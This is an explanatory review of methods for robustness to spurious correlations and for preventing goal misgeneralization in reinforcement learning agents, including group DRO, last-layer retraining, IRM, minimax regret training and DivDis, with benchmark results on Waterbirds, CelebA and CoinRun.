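Regularization limits how closely a network can fit its training data, which keeps those losses from vanishing. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms. The first adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters, and they raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second stops training early, in this case after one pass through the data.

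| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on test images. A network that cannot fit every training image must misclassify some, and errors in the smallest group add least to the average loss that ERM minimizes. With the strong regularization penalty, the ERM network classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even in training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

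Models also generalize less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and by 1.0 point in the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

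### Using the first model's mistakes

Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, requires these labels only for a small validation set. Networks tend to learn easy features first, so if training stops early enough, the images a network still misclassifies are often those in which the easy feature points to the wrong label. The method therefore trains one network by ERM for a limited time, then trains a second on data in which each training image the first misclassified appears many times.

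On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These 49 images made up 19.1% of its errors. More than half were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because waterbirds are the rarer label. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the benefit comes from balancing the two labels rather than from countering the shortcut.

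Replacing each image that the second network trained on more often with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The first network's mistakes therefore seem to be useful mainly for estimating which groups need more weight.

The method still depends on group labels, because someone has to use them to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and worse outside that range. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But they didn't need many labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%, though half as many gave 76.0%.

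### Retraining only the last layer

Both methods so far change how the whole network is trained. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that it is often enough to correct the weight that the last layer gives to the core features. The procedure is to train a network by ERM, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small set in which all groups count equally (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026, *SAGE*). That set usually comes from the validation data.

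A toy example shows why this can work. Suppose the frozen layers supply two numbers, b for the bird and s for the scenery, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer computes b + 2s and outputs "waterbird" if the result is positive. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird even though b is correct. In a balanced set the scenery doesn't predict the label, so refitting the last layer might give 2b + 0.2s. The same bird then gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and is classified correctly.

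With ResNet-50, the standard image network in this research, last-layer retraining reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. It roughly matched group DRO without using group labels for the training images.

In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that the last layer accounts for much of the problem. They trained the earlier layers on Waterbirds in four different ways. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they refitted the last layer, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. Most of the difference between the training methods had therefore come from the original last layers.

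The new layer needs suitable data. In another of their tests, a last layer fitted on balanced validation images reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, while one fitted on balanced training images reached 73.8%. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is about 25 times as large as in Waterbirds, the figures were 89.4% and 87.6%. Training images may work less well because the frozen layers have already adapted to the few exceptions among them, so those images no longer resemble new ones. But the gap isn't the same everywhere. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists 90.2% on Waterbirds for a version that uses training data.

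The training of the earlier layers also affects the result. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, deliberately used a simple training setup, and last-layer retraining gave them only 81.2% on Waterbirds. They evaluated on a different selection of images, so the comparison with 92.9% isn't exact, but a difference this large suggests that the published scores depend on careful training of the features.

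Their main experiment leaves the network unchanged. It lets a classifier give both labels when it is unsure, and sets a threshold so that the answer includes the right label about 90% of the time. With one threshold for all images, an ordinary model's answers included the right label for 89% of test images overall but only 51% of the worst group, waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds for each group raised the 51% to about 85%. The classifier's answers then better reflect its uncertainty about waterbirds on land, but its ability to recognize them does not improve.

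### Simple rebalancing

Just Train Twice seems to work mostly by changing how much each group counts. Designers who know the groups can do that directly, by drawing training images from each group equally often or by discarding images until the groups are the same size.

Rebalancing the groups takes little work and is hard to beat by much. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the groups equally, they got 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Octadion and colleagues applied both methods to the last layer only. Balancing the groups by discarding images gave 63.2% on Waterbirds and 75.3% on CelebA, compared with 65.4% and 75.7% for group DRO. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have rated as toxic or not, Wang and colleagues list a rebalancing method at 72.0% and group DRO at 70.0%.

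Equal sampling can fail, however. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Equal sampling reached 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, below the 66.4% of ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, although some groups may be harder to learn than others of the same size. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. With other losses, such weights may not exist, and even when they do, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

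### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. Designers sort the training data by where it came from, and the method looks for one rule that is the best possible in every source. They don't have to name the spurious feature. In the earlier ice cream example, "people in shorts buy ice cream 74% of the time" is right in one town and far off in the other, whereas a rule based on sunshine would hold in both.

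A common version adds this penalty to the loss:

λ · Σ_e (dR_e(α · f)/dα at α = 1)²

R_e is the average loss in source e, f is the model's score for an input, and α is a number that rescales it. If rescaling would lower the loss in some source, the rule isn't optimal there and the penalty is positive. A prediction of 74% corresponds to a score of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. With the usual two-class loss, the derivative is 0 in the sunnier town and 1.05 · (0.74 − 0.26) = 0.50 in the other, so the penalty is about 0.25λ.

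IRM has a mixed record. It did well on a task with coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but the correlation reverses in the test. IRM scored 66.9%, while ERM scored 17.1%, much worse than guessing. The gains were much smaller on two versions of Spawrious, a benchmark with dog breeds in different locations. IRM's average test accuracy was 74.9% and 60.9%, compared with 71.3% and 58.7% for ERM and 80.4% and 68.9% for another method. Wang and colleagues used a penalty that combines IRM with a related term. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.9% to 73.0%, but the difference disappeared after they retrained the last layer.

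The method also requires the shortcut's reliability to vary between sources. If the background predicts the label equally well in all of them, a background rule can be optimal everywhere and incur no penalty. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so IRM would have had no such variation to use.

### The scores so far

Several newer methods build on these ideas. Jo and colleagues extend group DRO by also training on slightly altered versions of each image's internal features, altering them more for smaller groups. ProME, by Wang and colleagues, tries many versions of the earlier layers and keeps the one that does best after last-layer retraining. SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, needs no group labels, even for validation. It clusters the images within each label, uses an image generator to produce more images for the rare clusters, and retrains the last layer on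 a balanced synthetic set. The method assumes that the spurious feature is prominent enough to shape the clusters, which is plausible for backgrounds but less so for something like a small metal token in an X-ray.

In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested older methods on features from DINOv2, a family of image networks trained on large numbers of unlabelled pictures. They also reran iFAM, a method from *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) that learns which parts of an image to keep and hides the rest.

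Each pair of numbers in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. A dash marks a figure missing from the source in the last column.

| Method | Year of result | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2019 | validation | 97.0 / 63.7 | 94.9 / 47.8 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal sampling of groups | 2019 | training, validation | 95.1 / 88.0 | 92.9 / 83.3 | Sagawa and colleagues |
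| Group DRO | 2019 | training, validation | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 2021 | validation | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining, ResNet-50 | 2022 | validation | – / 92.9 | – / 88.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Extended group DRO | 2025 | training, validation | 92.6 / 90.8 | 92.7 / 90.4 | Jo and colleagues |
| SAGE | 2026 | none | – / 89.5 | – / 85.7 | Luo and colleagues |
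| ProME | 2026 | validation | – / 93.1 | – / 89.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Linear classifier on the largest DINOv2 | 2026 | none | 97.8 / 92.8 | – | Rammohan and colleagues |
| iFAM, rerun | 2026 | none | 98.8 / 96.1 | – | Rammohan and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining on a large DINOv2 | 2026 | yes, for the last layer | 97.7 / 97.1 | – | Rammohan and colleagues |

The highest worst-group accuracies from 2025 and 2026 are therefore 97.1% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Jo and colleagues list an older method, PDE, at 91.0% on CelebA, so accuracy on that benchmark has barely improved since group DRO reached 88.9%.

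Most of the progress on Waterbirds came from better features. Replacing ResNet-50 with a large DINOv2 network raised the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining from 92.9% to 97.1%. A plain linear classifier on the largest DINOv2, trained without group labels, did as well as the best methods of 2022. Large pretrained networks don't always help this much. Rammohan and colleagues also tried OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and got only 46.9% on the worst group when they used it only to match each picture to a label.

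Small differences in the table mean little because the teams used different settings and sometimes different networks. Published scores for ERM alone range from 60.0% to 74.9% on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues report that SAGE beats earlier methods that use no group labels, but Wang and colleagues list one of those methods at 89.1% on CelebA, above SAGE's 85.7%.

### What the benchmarks make easier

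Scores on Waterbirds partly reflect errors in the dataset's labels. Jo and colleagues point to a known mistake in which three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". With corrected labels, group DRO's score rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. That 3.5-point gain is larger than the differences between many leading methods, so some of the ranking may depend on how well each method handles wrong labels.

The birds also tend to be in the middle of the picture. Rammohan and colleagues cropped each image to its centre, without trying to find the bird, and a linear classifier on the largest DINOv2 then reached 94.9%. On a subset of images with off-centre birds, iFAM dropped by 18.2 points, and their method, which crops the image around whatever a small network attends to, dropped by 10.6. A method can apparently avoid the background shortcut by relying on another regularity in the same dataset.

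Tuning is also easier than it would be in practice, because Sagawa and colleagues built the validation set with each kind of bird equally common on both backgrounds. They warn that a skewed set would make tuning noisier. If the roughly 1,200 validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and one more mistake would change the measured accuracy on that group by seven points.

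The training data also contain counterexamples, which matters more for goal misgeneralization. In *Attention IoU* (2025), worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% as the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a linear classifier on features from CLIP, another network that learned from captioned images, and got 57.1% with a 95% correlation and 31.3% with a perfect one.

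Group DRO cannot compensate for groups missing from the training set, because it only raises the weight of existing examples. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Reweighting therefore helps when the correlation is imperfect, as in the original Waterbirds dataset, but not when it is perfect, as in CoinRun.

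A group that is present in training may still look different in the test. Jo and colleagues altered CelebA so that the blond men in training had no glasses and those in the test all wore them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, down from 89.3% on the original dataset. Their own method, which allows for such changes, fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%. They also altered Waterbirds so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. There group DRO reached 91.7%, slightly below its 94.1% with corrected labels. The protection group DRO gives appears to depend on what changes within the group.

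### Which conditions an agent's designers can meet

These methods work best when designers have a finite list of groups, know the spurious feature, have examples from every group, and can label every case correctly. The list doesn't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using gender itself and 37.8% for ERM.

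For CoinRun, the designers can meet all of these conditions now that they know the coin's position matters. They can sort levels by whether the coin is at the right-hand end, generate as many of each kind as they like, and rely on a reward that is correct wherever the coin is. Examples are harder to get for CelebA, where adding more blond men means collecting more photographs.

Knowing the spurious feature beforehand is much harder. In the original training levels, the agent also always started at the left and the coin was always next to a wall, and either could have been the spurious feature. Listing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Sagawa and colleagues had 64 groups with five attributes and one label, and twenty yes-or-no features of a level would give more than a million. An agent also influences which situations it meets. The shield-collecting agent described earlier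 went wrong after it had destroyed all the monsters, a situation that rarely came up in its short training episodes. Its designers could have made a group for that situation only if they had thought of it beforehand.

Whether designers can give correct feedback in every case depends on the task. A program can check whether an agent has touched a coin, but it's much harder to guarantee that people will correctly judge an answer to an unusual or dangerous question. A training method that concentrates on the cases with the highest loss will also concentrate on those where the feedback is wrong.

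Such a method can fail even with correct feedback if some cases are harder than others. Suppose designers applied group DRO to an agent by giving more weight to levels where it collects little reward. A level with an unreachable coin would keep gaining weight, although the agent had nothing to learn there. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing the agent's return in each level with the best return obtainable there.

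## Preventing wrong goals in reinforcement learning agents

The simplest way to stop an agent from running past the coin is to put the coin somewhere else in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped more.

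### Varied training

CoinRun levels vary a lot even without this change. The program that generates them rearranges the enemies and obstacles, which is probably why the agent's skills carried over to new levels. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so this variation gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because 5% of the training images in Waterbirds contradict the background rule and ordinary training still does badly on the worst group. One likely reason is that a network can memorize the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds, while a level generator keeps producing new ones.

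The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training, either. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind, they spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of the level. The resulting agent also reached coins placed in the other 80%.

Varying the goal's position worked less well in the cheese maze, where the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. While that region was small, an agent would do well by going to the corner and then looking around for cheese, which may be why the agents kept relying on location. Neither team tested why the two games differed, so the 20% figure is not a rule of thumb for other tasks.

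In both games the researchers knew what to vary, because they had designed their tests around the position of the coin or the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to identify what to vary. They trained an agent in the cheese maze for two thirds of the planned time, then gave GPT-4 a description of the task and 300 of the agent's runs. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It also listed other possible problems, such as a mouse that always starts from the same place.

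Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that designers might have no reward function for mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so they did not simply train the agent in such mazes. Instead, they let the agent run in them, had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the original reward.

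This improved the agent's test reward for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, and made no difference for the other three. One of those three was size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so a reward model that penalizes going to the corner instead of the cheese had nothing to penalize. The agent needed training mazes in which the cheese was somewhere other than the corner, regardless of who supplied the feedback.

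GPT-4 was a fairly weak supervisor. It correctly judged whether a run reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the 77% is a poor guide to how well a language model would do now.

### What minimax regret guarantees

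If the designers have a level generator that occasionally misplaces the coin, but don't know that this matters, they could use an automatic procedure to search for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, examines this idea in theory and in experiments.

Let V(π; θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ. Regret is the gap between this and the best expected return that any policy could get in the same level:

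G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Two training objectives follow from these definitions:

maximum expected value: max_π V(π; Λ_train)

minimax expected regret: min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is a distribution over levels, and V(π; Λ) and G(π; Λ) are averages over it. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the first objective, with a fixed training distribution. In the second, an adversary picks the distribution that gives the policy the most regret, and the policy is trained to do well even on that distribution.

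Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best return by more than C. Such levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of the situations the agent meets later. Real training never finds the optimum, so they allow it to stop at any policy within ε of the best.

The first theorem concerns expected value. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, then some policy counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy goal after the shift, where it falls short by more than βC. One such policy pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.

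Under the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum comes within ε of the best possible return after the shift, whatever α and β are. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has at most ε regret under every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the agent sees only part of each level, the guarantee must also allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

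Suppose the coin is misplaced in 2% of levels and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end and misses every misplaced coin gets 0.98 on average, while a perfect agent gets 1. Training that accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best can accept this one. But the agent's regret in the levels with misplaced coins is 1, the highest possible. An adversary would choose only those levels, raising the agent's average regret from 0.02 to 1. An agent within 0.02 of the minimax optimum could miss no more than 2% of the coins under any mixture of levels.

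This doesn't contradict the CoinRun result, even though 2% was exactly the share of misplaced coins with which Langosco and colleagues largely cured the problem. The first theorem shows only that training *could* end with the wrong goal. It leaves out inductive bias, which affects how likely that is. An agent that has reached 0.98 also keeps getting a training signal from the levels it fails, and the theorem no longer applies once training has brought the loss below 0.02. Langosco and colleagues didn't try shares between zero and 2%, so their results don't show how few misplaced coins would have been enough.

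### Automatic environment design

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing mazes in training, from 0.001% to 10%, with zero and 100% for comparison. They used three kinds of maze on a small grid. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones.

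Ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, needed about 10% distinguishing mazes to prevent the wrong goal in the corner and keys-and-chests games, and about 1% in the dish game. Below those shares, the agents still did well in the usual mazes and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. Training for longer helped slightly. In the dish game, agents that met distinguishing mazes 0.1% of the time gradually recovered after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

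The regret-based methods belong to a family called unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses the training levels. Prioritized level replay repeatedly samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels and trains the agent on levels from the store. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing maze but couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

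These methods usually found the rare mazes and used them much more often than random sampling would. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero, down to one in 100,000.

An experiment with the dish game suggests that regret-based training can also counteract an inductive bias. The researchers had marked the dish's position in six of the agent's input grids and the cheese's in only one. When they marked the dish in just one grid too, ordinary training did fairly well even with few distinguishing mazes. Marking the dish in more grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

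When training included no distinguishing mazes, the main methods had none to find. A version of ACCEL that could edit mazes by moving the cheese anywhere still succeeded, but its designers had to include that type of edit. Some agents that did well overall also failed when the researchers moved the cheese to certain places within a single maze.

Estimating regret is a harder problem. The best possible return in an environment is usually unknown, so the practical version of these methods uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose a maze has three chests within reach, but the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Calculating regret exactly avoided this, but it required a program that compared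 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each maze. Such a calculation is infeasible for most tasks people want agents to do.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret. That would partly address Ngo and colleagues' worry that greater capability makes a wrong goal more harmful, but only where the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds, which the theory assumes.

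### Regret compared with worst-case loss

If group DRO were used to train an agent, it would keep prioritizing levels where the coin is unreachable, because it weights levels by loss rather than regret. The table compares the two measures for an agent in the cheese maze that always goes to the corner. For simplicity, reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the agent's loss is 1 minus its return.

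| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese behind a wall, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is the same in the second and third mazes, but an agent can learn something only from the second.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed their methods to look for mazes with low return, the methods mostly stored unsolvable mazes. In the corner game, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with only about 18% of the usual mazes and 7% of the distinguishing ones. The agents failed even in the usual mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

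The same issue arises in supervised learning, where some inputs are harder to classify than others. If one group of photographs is so blurred that no classifier can get more than 70% right, the loss on that group will stay high even for the best possible model. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that minimizing the worst-case loss doesn't guarantee low regret on every possible test distribution, but that minimizing the worst-case regret does under suitable conditions.

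How much it matters whether an agent minimizes worst-case regret or worst-case loss depends on the problem. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies models that predict a number from a weighted sum of features when the test data differ from the training data by a limited amount. As that amount shrinks towards zero, minimizing worst-case loss gives regret that falls at the best achievable rate. For larger shifts, its regret can be much higher than the best method's, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Minimizing worst-case regret achieves the best rate for those shifts too, but so does a simpler method that penalizes large weights in a particular way.

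Regret therefore seems the better objective for training an agent in generated levels, if designers can estimate it. Neither objective helps if no available level separates the intended goal from the proxy. In that case, designers need a way to detect the ambiguity when the agent first encounters it.

### Keeping several rules in play

Ordinary training returns one rule even if several fit the data. In the flight-booking example, the weights [−1, −5, −3] and [1, −5, 2] both fit Alice's two bookings. A program that kept both would have detected that they favored different options when the choice was between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, and could have asked her which she preferred.

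Shah and colleagues suggest a similar approach as a general remedy, in which the system represents all the rules that do well in training and defers to people when the rules conflict. They also point out difficulties. A system that acts only when every rule supports the same action may be too cautious to be useful. If it keeps 100 rules, and each independently conflicts with the proposed action in 1% of new situations, at least one will conflict with it in 63% of situations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Weighting the rules by plausibility avoids this, but the outcome may depend heavily on the weights someone chose beforehand.

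A large network can fit its training data with too many different rules to list, so a practical method has to find a few that differ in relevant ways. Training several networks from different random seeds often isn't enough, because they all tend to learn the same simple feature. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead use one network with several output layers, or heads, and train the heads to learn different rules.

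The DivDis method uses labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. For example, every cow in the training pictures might stand on grass and every camel on sand, while the unlabelled pictures include some cows in the desert. One of the model's heads can fit the training data by using the animal and another by using the ground, and their predictions will differ on the desert cows.

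The training loss is

Σᵢ L_train(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ_{i≠j} MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is one head. The first term makes every head fit the labelled data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The last term stops a head from giving nearly the same answer to every unlabelled picture, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra terms count.

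Lee and colleagues use mutual information because rewarding disagreement alone could teach one head to give the opposite of the other's answer. Suppose half of the unlabelled pictures show cows and half show camels, and each animal appears equally often on grass and sand. If both heads go by the ground, their answers always match and the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one head goes by the ground and the other always gives the opposite answer, the mutual information is still 0.69, because each answer can be predicted from the other. It falls to zero when one head goes by the ground and the other by the animal.

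After training, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. In the cow-and-camel case, one labeled picture of a cow in a desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the 100% version of Waterbirds, where no training image contradicts the background rule. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. An ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify images by the bird. DivDis with four labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

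Group DRO has nothing to reweight in this situation, so the improvement is important. But DivDis still needs counterexamples, though they can be unlabeled. Lee and colleagues took theirs from the original validation set, in which half the birds of each kind are on the wrong background. The method was also less impressive on the original CelebA data, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Just Train Twice did much better there when tuned with group labels, but worse when tuned without them.

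Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an agent in *CoinRun*, using ACE, an algorithm that belongs to the company Aligned AI. ACE compared rewarded and unrewarded screens from ordinary training with unrewarded screens from 50 levels in which the coin had moved. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each function and chose the one for the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, with the chosen function as its reward.

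| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training, coin always at the end | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The last agent sometimes went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is good evidence that the last agent's goal had changed. But it missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others can't easily find out why it worked or whether it would find the right two candidates in a less familiar game.

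### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help during a task, without anyone having to work out the competing rules in advance. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Whenever it asked for help, a mentor agent that had trained with randomly placed coins chose its next move.

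The agent asked for help when it seemed unsure what to do, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty, each with a range of thresholds, on 1,000 levels. With each measure, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure was clearly better than the others.

However, the agent mostly asked too late, after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, because a coin along the way creates no uncertainty for an agent whose goal is to move right.

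Trinh and colleagues then used a separate program to detect unusual observations. The program worked only slightly better on the raw screens, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels, but clearly better on the agent's internal features. Asking at random moments, however, did about as well as the best of these methods and significantly better than asking when unsure. Random questions probably helped because some came early, before the agent had missed the coin.

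To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than every other method. The policy given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked less often when a coin was visible (6.1% of the time, against 13.4% when it wasn't). It asked near ledges, where the test levels often had coins.

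Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on those features can detect that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect. The features might contain information about the coin that the second policy had not used because asking for help near ledges worked well enough. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

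Helping also takes up the mentor's time. An agent that asks at every step would perform as well as its mentor but save nobody any work. Trinh and colleagues compared methods at the same frequency of asking rather than setting a penalty for each question, because the right penalty varies so much between uses. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when a novice agent should hand over to an expert, gives the policy making this decision both a reward and a penalty for help.

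Developers can train agents to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on database queries and software tasks where they may need to ask a person for help. Its score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is low if many questions are unnecessary, and recall is low if the agent fails to ask about things it needs to know. An agent that asks about everything might have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives a score of only 0.18. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on this idea improved both precision and recall. Agents trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa.

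That transfer is encouraging, and the benchmark addresses a fault in ordinary training, which doesn't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. But learning to notice missing information may not be enough for an agent with a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, had all the information it needed to pursue its wrong goal of moving right.

### Features that never change in training

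All of these remedies depend on finding a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues explain why this will often fail outside a game. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic that Alice met her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice would like it" led to the same bookings, because none of its training took place during a pandemic.

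Many features of the world always stay constant during training. Shah and colleagues mention that there is no major world war, that clean water is cheap and fairly plentiful in developed countries, and that quantum computers haven't replaced ordinary ones. Designers could write practice conversations set in a pandemic, but only if they had thought of pandemics. A regret-maximizing adversary can choose only among the situations its generator can produce, and DivDis needs unlabelled examples from the new circumstances, when none exist yet. Asking for help might work if the assistant noticed that the pandemic was relevant to where Alice wanted to eat, but an assistant that firmly preferred restaurants would have no reason to ask.

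Training doesn't always have to cover every case. An agent trained with coins in the last 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere, so a little variation in a feature is sometimes enough. But when a feature never varies in training, nothing in the training data distinguishes a goal that depends on it from one that doesn't.

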